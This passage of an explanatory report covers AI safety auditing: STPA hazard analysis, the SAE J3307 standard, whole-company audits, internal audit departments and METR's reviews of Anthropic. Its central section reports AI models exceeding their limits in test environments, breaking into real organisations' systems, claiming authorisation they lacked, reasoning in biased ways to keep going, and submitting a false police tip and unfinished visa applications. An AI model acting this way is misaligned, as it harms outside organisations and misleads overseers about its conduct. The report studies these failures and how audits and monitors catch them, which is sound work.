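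Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Registration filled within days, but only about half of the registrants attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Holthaus reports this candidly, although he advocates STPA. Google still needs experts to guide most analyses. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers discuss adapting the "pure" method to make it more practical for commercial software.

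An AI company that updates its models every few weeks could not repeat a full analysis for each update, but it could analyse the launch process once and revise the analysis when the process changes. It could also start by examining only the feedback in that process. Holthaus says that when his team introduces STPA to a group, they frequently find missing or inadequate feedback as soon as they draw the diagram. In one four-box diagram of a real system, they immediately noticed that one controller lacked information it needed for its decisions. An auditor could diagram a launch group and check for missing feedback in an afternoon, if the group's members were willing to talk.

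Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgments open to inspection. That defence is reasonable, but the variation means a company cannot treat one team's list of hazards as complete.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of published trials inside AI companies. Carlucci, Barrett, Mylius and their colleagues all worked from outside, using public documents or simplified examples. Google develops AI models, but its published trials cover services such as Maps, cloud computing and internal networks. Mylius notes that the leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. Developers may do more than they publish. The case for STPA in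 AI development will rest mostly on its record elsewhere until a developer reports what an analysis of its training or launch process found and which findings were new to its staff.

### Auditing the analysis

In March 2025, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published J3307, a standard that sets out the steps of STPA and the documents each step should produce. SAE published it because governments, large organisations and their suppliers had begun to require STPA, and their contracts needed a definition of what counts. Auditors can now check a company's work against the standard. Without that check, a company could draw diagrams, fill in tables and call the result STPA without having done much analysis.

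*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes using the standard to audit a government-funded project. A talented team had spent years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results, and the sponsor had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. Thomas and Young reviewed the team's plans, diagrams, hazards and scenarios, and interviewed the team, the office in charge and neighbouring teams. They scored the project on 70 items, each from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed").

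| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%. The team used the vocabulary of STPA but did not carry out most of the required activities. Thomas and Young identified three contributing factors: the team had no guidance from anyone experienced, no formal training, and no plan for reviews and quality checks.

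The low score may partly reflect timing, because the team could not have followed the SAE standard before its publication in March 2025. The basic steps had been in the handbook since 2018, though, so timing cannot fully explain the score. Thomas also helped develop STPA and has an interest in showing that the team, not the method, was at fault. If supporters blame every failed analysis on poor execution, no result could count against the method. Distinguishing poor execution from a flawed method would require measuring how often teams that follow the standard closely still miss serious hazards.

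An auditor at an AI company could borrow the procedure and add some checks of the content. The auditor could pick a hazard and trace it through the documents to an unsafe control action, a scenario and finally a change that somebody made. If the analysis led to no change, it has not yet made anything safer. The auditor can also show the control diagram to the people in it and ask whether they receive the feedback it shows. Entries marked "not applicable" are worth rechecking, since an analyst in a hurry can use them to skip a difficult case.

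These checks are better at exposing careless work than at revealing what a careful team missed. To estimate how much was missed, the company could have two teams analyse the same process separately. Suppose one finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 30 scenarios are also half of all that exist, the total is about 60. The teams found 50 different scenarios between them, so both missed about 10. The true number is probably higher, because a scenario that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other too.

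A company with past incidents can run a more direct test. It gives the design documents and launch procedures from before an incident to analysts who do not know what happened, and checks whether they list the cause. Such analysts would be hard to find for a famous case such as the GPT-4o update, but most companies also have smaller incidents that never became public. Having a second group apply FMEA to the same documents would show whether the method made a difference.

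## Test environments shared between companies fail, July to October 2026

Perrow argued that a safety device is one more part that can cause an accident. In 2026, this happened with the tests that AI companies run before a launch. Developers test how well a model could attack computer systems by having it carry out attacks inside an artificial network. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into the machines of an invented company and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Developers switch off some safeguards for these exercises, because filters that block hacking would hide what the model can do.

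The security firm Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for several AI companies, including Anthropic. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. It found that Claude models had reached the real internet from Irregular's environment and broken into the systems of real organisations, although the models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents. A longer assessment published on 9 September added a fourth.

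| Model | Trouble with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the invented one | Got into the real company's database and took user records | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
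| Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

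Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment. Anthropic's July report attributes the open network to a misunderstanding between the two companies and to a misconfiguration that neither knew about. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Irregular also promises clearer documentation to prevent misunderstandings.

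The two explanations call for different checks. If Irregular meant the environment to have internet access and Anthropic wrote a prompt for one without it, each part matched its own specification. This would clearly be an interaction failure, and comparing the two specifications would have exposed it. If both companies had agreed on a sealed network and someone left it open, checking the environment alone would have caught the error, as with the Mars orbiter's unit error. The public accounts do not show which explanation is right.

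The matching company name is a clearer case of an interaction failure. Irregular usually checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed a little-known domain. The name would have been harmless if the network had been sealed instead of open.

Other developers used the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google became the fourth developer affected, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google learned of this at the end of July but decided it did not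 need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, which fits the incidents with the matching name. But Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different exercise, so the open network affected more than one. The first known incident was in January, and none of the four developers reported the problem before late July. Sharing a vendor did help spread the warning, as Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

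### Which conditions were necessary?

Several conditions had to occur together before anyone was harmed. For each one, an auditor can ask whether removing only that condition would have prevented the harm.

| Condition | Would removing it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|
| Open network path | Yes, in all four incidents |
| A prompt that denied internet access | Possibly for Mythos 5 and the research model, but probably not for Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real |
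| No stated limits on where to look for the flag | Probably in some runs |
| An unreachable target and no working way to stop | Probably for the research model and Opus 4.6 |
| Safeguards switched off | Yes in at least three incidents, but the safeguards would have stopped the exercises too |
| No live monitoring | Probably, if the monitor could end a run |
| The models' recklessness | Yes, if the model had checked its authority before acting |

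The first answer is the most certain, because no model could have reached the victims without a route to the internet. Most of the others are based on experiments in which Anthropic replayed part of a stored transcript with some detail changed. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that a machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original method of publishing the package, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

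A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule at the top of the prompt might have become much less effective. A firm message that access was prohibited stopped Opus 4.7 every time.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute also suggests that a more accurate prompt is not enough. In July, the institute deliberately gave models internet access. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the models were allowed to attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. The institute counted 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the scope of the test.

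Anthropic's own software contributed to the January incident. Opus 4.6 found that its exercise had become impossible and tried to end it, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried seven more times. In replays of the research model's incident, Anthropic provided a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, and the model always used it within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

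The safeguards on released models are harder to use as a remedy. Anthropic's filters would have blocked the three incidents it tested, but they trigger within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe a cyberattack, so leaving them on would have stopped the tests as well as the harm. Live monitors that are given the limits of an exercise are more promising. Anthropic found that its new monitors reliably catch these behaviours, though it built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

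### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. In their written reasoning, the models had usually treated the systems they attacked as part of the exercise, in which they had been told to attack. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company.

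A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. By 9 September, Anthropic was calling these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a reckless model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

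In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the incident without its context and judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 clearly said so only about 1% of the time after taking an action. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer whether the system was real, while the original model often ignored the question. But silence doesn't explain the whole difference, because the original also described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation.

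Anthropic then changed the evidence just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. With stronger signs of a real system, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as before. Unless the evidence was unambiguous, the model's stated belief seems to have had little influence on what it did.

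Anthropic also restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original decision to stop, the most encouraging part of the July report, may therefore have been luck.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still blamed the environment for giving the models false information, which they believed. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but it does not fit Opus 4.7, which continued after writing that it had found a real website. In follow-up questions, the model said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to enter the system. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no permission.

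The Opus 4.7 evidence is the most convincing because it does not depend on guessing what a model believed. The July report mentioned that this model continued after recognising a real system, so Anthropic had reason to doubt its first diagnosis from the start. The later experiments relied on AI graders that Anthropic could not fully check by hand, and its tools for inspecting the models' internal computations gave only weak support. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

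### Environment or model?

These incidents required both a reckless model and an environment with an open network. Either a careful model or a sealed network would have prevented the harm, so blaming only the model or only the environment would leave out a necessary cause.

The blame cannot be divided into shares. Closing the network would have prevented all of the harm. To see how much a better model might help, Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, a reduction of about 60%. If the same reduction applied to the real incidents, the harm prevented by each repair would add up to about 160% of the total. The sum exceeds 100% because the two repairs would prevent some of the same harm, as with the removals in the sycophancy example.

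A sealed network makes one environment safe for almost any model, including a worse one. A more careful model is also safer in places where the internet has to stay on, such as the UK institute's test or a customer's office. But careful behaviour can come too late. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes Google's report that Gemini ended each intrusion only after it had broken in and worked out that it was inside a real company's system.

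### What pre-release audits had missed

Anthropic's earlier safety reports had described milder cases of both problems, such as a model that justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But its audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Nor did they adequately cover runs of thousands of turns, which gave the models in these incidents a long time to rationalize continuing. Anthropic had also not closely tracked biased reasoning from one training run to the next.

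Anthropic may have released the less aligned of two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first version with some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model on those tasks only for accepting failure. It trained the second without these tasks and with new penalties for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

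The company now says removing those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). The original comparison could not have shown which change caused the decline, because the two versions differed in both the tasks and the rewards. A four-version test could have separated the two effects, but it would have required two more training runs. As with GPT-4o, the developer had a weak warning about the model's behaviour and a clear preference from the people who tried it.

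Gaps in Anthropic's quality checks also help explain why it missed the problem. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It also spent the spring securing its internal systems. Anthropic says this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". After tests, it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

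Anthropic has added exercises modelled on the incidents to its standard tests. These will detect a repeat of the known problem more reliably than an unfamiliar one. Another weakness is that they are simulations. When Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in them, it always expressed the correct belief that its environment was fake, so nobody can tell from these runs what it would have done in a real one.

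### Searching 481 million transcripts

Auditors can search stored transcripts for a suspected incident, but the search can miss it. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an AI agent to search for relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained the January incident.

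Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing, in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for harmful behaviour.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That sounds reassuring, but four cases say little about how many incidents a search misses. If it finds each incident with probability p, it finds all four with probability p⁴. The lowest detection rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

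p⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.47

Finding all four incidents therefore supports a detection rate of about 47% or more. A search that misses half of all incidents on average would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Even the 47% holds only if the four incidents were a fair sample of those that might exist, and they probably were not. All four came from hacking exercises by one vendor. Anthropic had already found them by other means, and the people who designed the new search knew what they looked like. An incident with a different vendor, or one that left no network address in the transcript, could be much harder to find.

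### Planted cases

An auditor can measure a search's detection rate by planting cases among the transcripts it covers. Someone outside the search team writes realistic transcripts of incidents, mixes them with the real ones, keeps a private list, and counts how many the search finds. If it finds all 59 planted cases, the detection rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). If it finds 45 of 50, the rate is at least about 80%, with the same confidence.

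The cases have to enter the search before its first stage, because testing the second stage alone would overstate the share of incidents the whole search finds. If the first stage forwards 90% of incidents and the second recognises 90% of those, the whole search finds only 81%.

The planted cases should also vary, because copies of the four known incidents would be too easy to find. Irregular says its incidents usually appeared late in a run, often after hundreds of turns, so some planted cases should hide a single bad action near the end of a long, otherwise ordinary transcript. Others should involve different vendors and kinds of harm. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of incident the auditor thought to plant.

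Planting cases only among the 141,006 runs would not have exposed the fault in Anthropic's first review, because the missing transcripts were outside that collection. An auditor can check for gaps by comparing the collection with a separate record, such as the vendor's list of runs or the log of requests to the model. The auditor can also plant a harmless marked run in the vendor's environment and see whether its transcript reaches the search.

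### Testing the network itself

Reading transcripts is a slow way to find an open network because only a tiny share of runs caused harm. The route to the internet was presumably open in every run of an affected exercise, so one direct test could have found it.

The tester sets up a harmless server on the internet and tries to send it a message from inside the environment. If the message arrives, the environment is not sealed. The tester should also open the connection deliberately once and confirm that the message gets through, since a broken test would give the same result as a sealed network. The tester should run the test from every machine the model could come to control. In the research model's exercise, the way out was through the target machines, so a test from the model's starting point alone could have passed.

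Vendors need to repeat the test before each run because someone may have changed a setting since the last one. The test finds routes that are already open, but not software flaws that a capable model could use to create one. To look for those flaws, Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

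### Checking what a vendor assumes

A network test would have caught this fault, but a developer and a vendor also share other assumptions. An auditor could have both companies answer the same list of questions separately. If they filled in one document together, one might accept the other's answer without noticing that its own system worked differently. A test should then confirm each answer where possible.

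| Shared assumption | Check before each run |
|---|---|
| The network is sealed | Try to reach an outside server from every machine |
| The target is fictional | Search again for real companies and domains with that name |
| The task has a solution | Confirm that the target is running and that someone can reach the flag |
| The model knows its limits | Read the prompt for explicit instructions about what it may attack |
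| The model can stop | Give the command to abort and see whether the run ends |
| Someone is watching | Break a rule harmlessly and time the response |

Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators include most of these checks. Under these rules, a prompt should also give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make a claim about the environment. The instruction still applies if the network is accidentally open, which would make the claim false. The published rules do not require a test of the abort command, although the January incident shows why one would be useful.

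Irregular plans to document each exercise's assumptions with its customers and to recheck names before every run, because people register new domains all the time. OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test and notice of incidents. None of the three companies has reported how often the new checks find a fault.

Under time pressure, teams could start skipping the connection, name and abort checks. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for a model, so a check that takes an engineer half a day will be hard to fit in. The checks should run automatically and block the exercise if any of them fails.

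### Unintended actions on real websites

Isolation cannot protect people when a test is supposed to use real websites. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents from its evaluations and internal use of Claude. In one, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of them, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

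Each part of that setup could have looked reasonable. Random pages give a varied test, and inventing a typical task for a page is useful practice for a browser agent. The combination was dangerous because some pages have forms that go to real people, and nothing prevented the model from submitting one. A software rule blocking submissions to sites not on an approved list would have prevented the false tip, whatever the model decided.

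In another incident, a Claude model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway, so an instruction alone was too weak a control. The New York Times, which Willison quotes, reported that the forms were 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's site, citing two people with knowledge of the incidents. The department did not process them. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

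Anthropic did not tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

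A search for break-ins could easily miss a transcript like this one, because the model was supposed to be on the internet and filling in a public form is not hacking. An auditor would have to search for a broader kind of event, such as any message sent to someone outside the company.

An auditor can find out why victims learn of incidents so late by separating the time a company takes to detect an incident from the time it takes to notify the victims. Anthropic identified its first three hacking incidents on 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations three days later, but the earliest incident dated from April. The Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed from January to August. In those cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident.

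## Auditing the whole company, 2026

One of the models that escaped from Irregular's exercises was an internal research model, and the open network belonged to a vendor. An auditor hired to examine one released model would have had little reason to look at either. Six months before those incidents became public, Brundage and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should assess an AI developer as a whole and treat each model as only part of the evidence.

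Under the proposal, outside experts with access to confidential information would verify a leading developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft and tampering, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI.

### Four abstraction errors

An abstraction error is a wrong conclusion about a whole company or system drawn from a correct finding about one part. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds.

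**Portfolio blindness** occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved model and assumes that the others are similar. A developer usually has many models at once, including unfinished versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's chatbot refuses to help with hacking, while 200 of the company's engineers use an unfiltered version that can access the company's servers. The auditor would still know little about the riskier version.

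**Configuration drift** occurs when someone changes the system around a model after the test, or when the tested setup never matched the live one. Engineers can change the system prompt, filters, routing, memory or tools without changing the model's parameters. For example, Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code made the same models worse at programming. A blog post on the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to limit chemical and biological misuse. Whatever the cause, anyone who relied on a test of the complete filter would have been wrong about the live system during those eleven months.

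A third error is to assume that a system is safe because its parts are. The K2 Team's largest model refused nearly all harmful requests in chat but far fewer when it had a browser and files. Testing a model alone can also lead an auditor to overestimate the danger, because a model with a tendency to deceive may pose little risk behind strong controls.

**Boundary mismatch** concerns security. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store the model's parameters on a poorly protected server. Thieves who copied the parameters could run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

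They say these errors are not rare, though they do not count how many audits contain them. An auditor with a fixed budget who follows their remedy and covers the whole company will examine each part less thoroughly. They accept narrower audits, provided the auditors explain how the part they examined relates to the rest.

### Models, hardware and governance

Auditors would look at a company through three "lenses". The first is its models and the systems around them. The second is its computing hardware, including who can access it and what the company uses it for. The third is governance, which covers how people make decisions, who is responsible for what, and whether staff cut corners.

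Hardware records can reveal work that nobody mentioned. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and its listed training runs, tests and customer services add up to 190 million. The other 26 million, or 12%, might be idle time and failed runs, or they might have been used for a large model that the auditor doesn't know about. If the company can't explain the difference, it doesn't fully understand its own activities.

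Evidence about a company's governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust other evidence. For example, a test report needs more checking if it was written by a team whose launch depended on the result.

The lenses are most useful for finding interaction failures when auditors combine them. For example, the hardware records might show that training continued for three days after the last safety test, while the launch record shows that managers approved the model because of that test. Both records could be accurate, and only someone who compared the dates would see that the managers had relied on a test of an earlier version.

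### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level gives auditors all the access of the previous level and more.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs of several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
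| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its launch rules | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, all training data, and major decisions as they happen | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
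| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that nobody can secretly alter; facilities, at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

The costs are loose estimates. The proposal recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Brundage and colleagues expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

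The levels largely describe how well an audit would work if the company were hiding something. Interaction failures usually involve no deception, because the company does not know about the problem either. An auditor at the first level, who relies heavily on what the company says, would probably miss a misread harm score. An auditor at the second level could find it if the samples included that dataset and the interviews included both teams. The third level would help because every dataset and handoff would be in scope, although someone would still have to choose to examine the relevant one.

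### How long a finding lasts

An audit report describes a system as it was on certain dates. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with validity conditions, the assumptions that have to stay true for the finding to hold. If one stops being true, the finding should lapse automatically. For example, an auditor might conclude that an agent ignores at least 95% of malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and attach these conditions:

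| Condition | How people would notice a change | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters are the ones the auditor tested | A program compares the files on the servers with the audited ones | It lapses until someone repeats all the tests |
| The system prompt and filters are the same | A program compares them every day | It is on hold until a short set of tests passes |
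| The agent has no new tools | Engineers register every new tool | It no longer covers tasks that use the new tool |
| No serious incident of this kind has occurred | Staff check the incident log | Auditors investigate and decide what to test again |

Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so the proposal combines deep reviews of areas that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a launch or serious incident and continuous automatic monitoring of components such as filters and routing.

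Deciding which changes should invalidate a finding is difficult. If every prompt edit did, a company that edits its prompts twice a week would almost never have a valid finding. Counting only "major" changes would require someone to judge a change's importance before testing it, as Boeing's engineers did with MCAS. A reasonable compromise is to run a short automatic test after every change and a full one after larger changes. The short test should compare the live system with the version the auditor examined, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed.

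### An internal audit department

Unlike visiting outside auditors, an internal audit department can follow a company's work all year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a department might operate. It would be permanent and cover the whole company, whereas the five-stage audit that Raji and colleagues designed follows one product. The department's head would report directly to the board, so that the managers whose work it examines could not suppress its findings.

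The department would first work out what could go seriously wrong and list everything it might audit. It would choose audits from that list according to risk, and the board would approve the plan. An auditor looking for interaction failures would want the list to include handoffs as well as teams and systems.

Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but their results go out of date quickly, and they require scarce specialists and can delay launches. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid longer and require less knowledge of AI. Audits of governance are the cheapest and stay valid longest. A department with a tight budget could therefore be tempted to audit governance, for example by checking that committees met on schedule, and leave the models to others.

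How often to audit depends on the layer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of one model would be out of date for most of the year. By contrast, a yearly review of who can stop a launch might be enough. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with an employee in charge and outside specialists for particular jobs. To protect secrets, the company could let auditors read sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time.

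The paper proposes a design and does not report a trial of it at an AI company. It cites Jonas Schuett's warning that real independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company that its founders still lead. Reporting to the board gives an auditor little protection if the board rarely disagrees with the chief executive.

### When minor deficiencies combine

Auditors of a whole company will find many small faults and need a way to judge them together. American financial auditors have a rule for doing this with controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in a company's accounts, such as having a second person approve payments. A deficiency in these controls, or a combination of deficiencies, is a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts will go uncorrected. Auditors therefore consider together any deficiencies that affect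 the same account, even if each is minor alone. They also consider whether other controls might catch the error.

An AI auditor could group deficiencies by the harm they might allow. For example, if a company has three controls against launching an update that gives dangerous medical advice, and the auditor finds a deficiency in each, the auditor could group those three deficiencies together.

| Control | Chance of missing a bad update, as designed | Deficiency | Chance of missing it with the deficiency |
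|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 5% | The test sometimes runs on an earlier version | 30% |
| Launch review | 10% | Reviewers treat a missing result as a pass | 50% |
| Monitoring after launch | 10% | Nobody reads the alerts at weekends | 50% |

A bad update does serious harm only if all three controls miss it. If the controls work as designed, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%. Any one deficiency raises it to between 0.25% and 0.3%. With all three, it is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If the company prepares ten bad updates a year, controls working as designed would let one through every 200 years on average. With one deficiency, that becomes one every 33 to 40 years, so three auditors who each found one deficiency might each call it minor. With all three deficiencies, the company should expect about three harmful launches every four years.

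This is a large interaction. If the separate effects were additive, the chance would be only 0.7%. The calculation also assumes that the controls fail independently, but a rushed launch could easily weaken all three at once.

The rule is harder to apply to AI than to accounts, where auditors can measure an error in money. An AI company would have to decide beforehand which harms are serious and which controls guard against each. Otherwise an auditor could combine unrelated complaints into an alarming total, or a manager could dismiss each complaint on its own. The hazards and controls from an STPA would be a sensible starting point.

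Disclosed mistakes need the same sorting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz called some of the disclosures alarming but had expected mistakes at least as bad. To judge how serious the mistakes are together, a reader would first have to find out which of them weakened protection against the same harm.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published the longest series of outside reviews of one company's safety arguments. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the limited level. METR published four more reviews in 2026.

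| Published | Risk that Anthropic assessed | What METR could use | METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | The risk was very low, but parts of the argument were weak |
| May | Opus 4.6 automating research | The report, further non-public material, and evidence from the March review | The risk was very low, but the report did not adequately support this |
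| October | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Only Anthropic's internal report | The risk was low, but the method was questionable |
| November | Newer models automating research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about its alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

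Later disclosures show how much a review of this kind can miss. In March, Anthropic apparently did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, or about the larger of the two errors that had exposed the model's reasoning to reward code. Honest answers to METR's questions would not have revealed either problem, so METR would have needed to search the transcripts and the reward code's inputs itself.

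In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in which Anthropic had asked people about their use of its model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". For example, if none of 15 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can do a junior researcher's job, as many as 18% of all employees could still think so, because a sample of 15 would miss them about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵). METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

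METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. With only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published a second review that anticipated them but advised readers to rely on the first. The review therefore led to a better document, but this does not show whether anyone at Anthropic then made a different decision.

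Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and call it relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

Some of METR's other work had more concrete results, in that it found vulnerabilities a company can repair, whereas a disagreement about how to interpret a survey may change nothing. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk from AI agents they use internally, which it published as the *Frontier Risk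 Report (February to March 2026)*.

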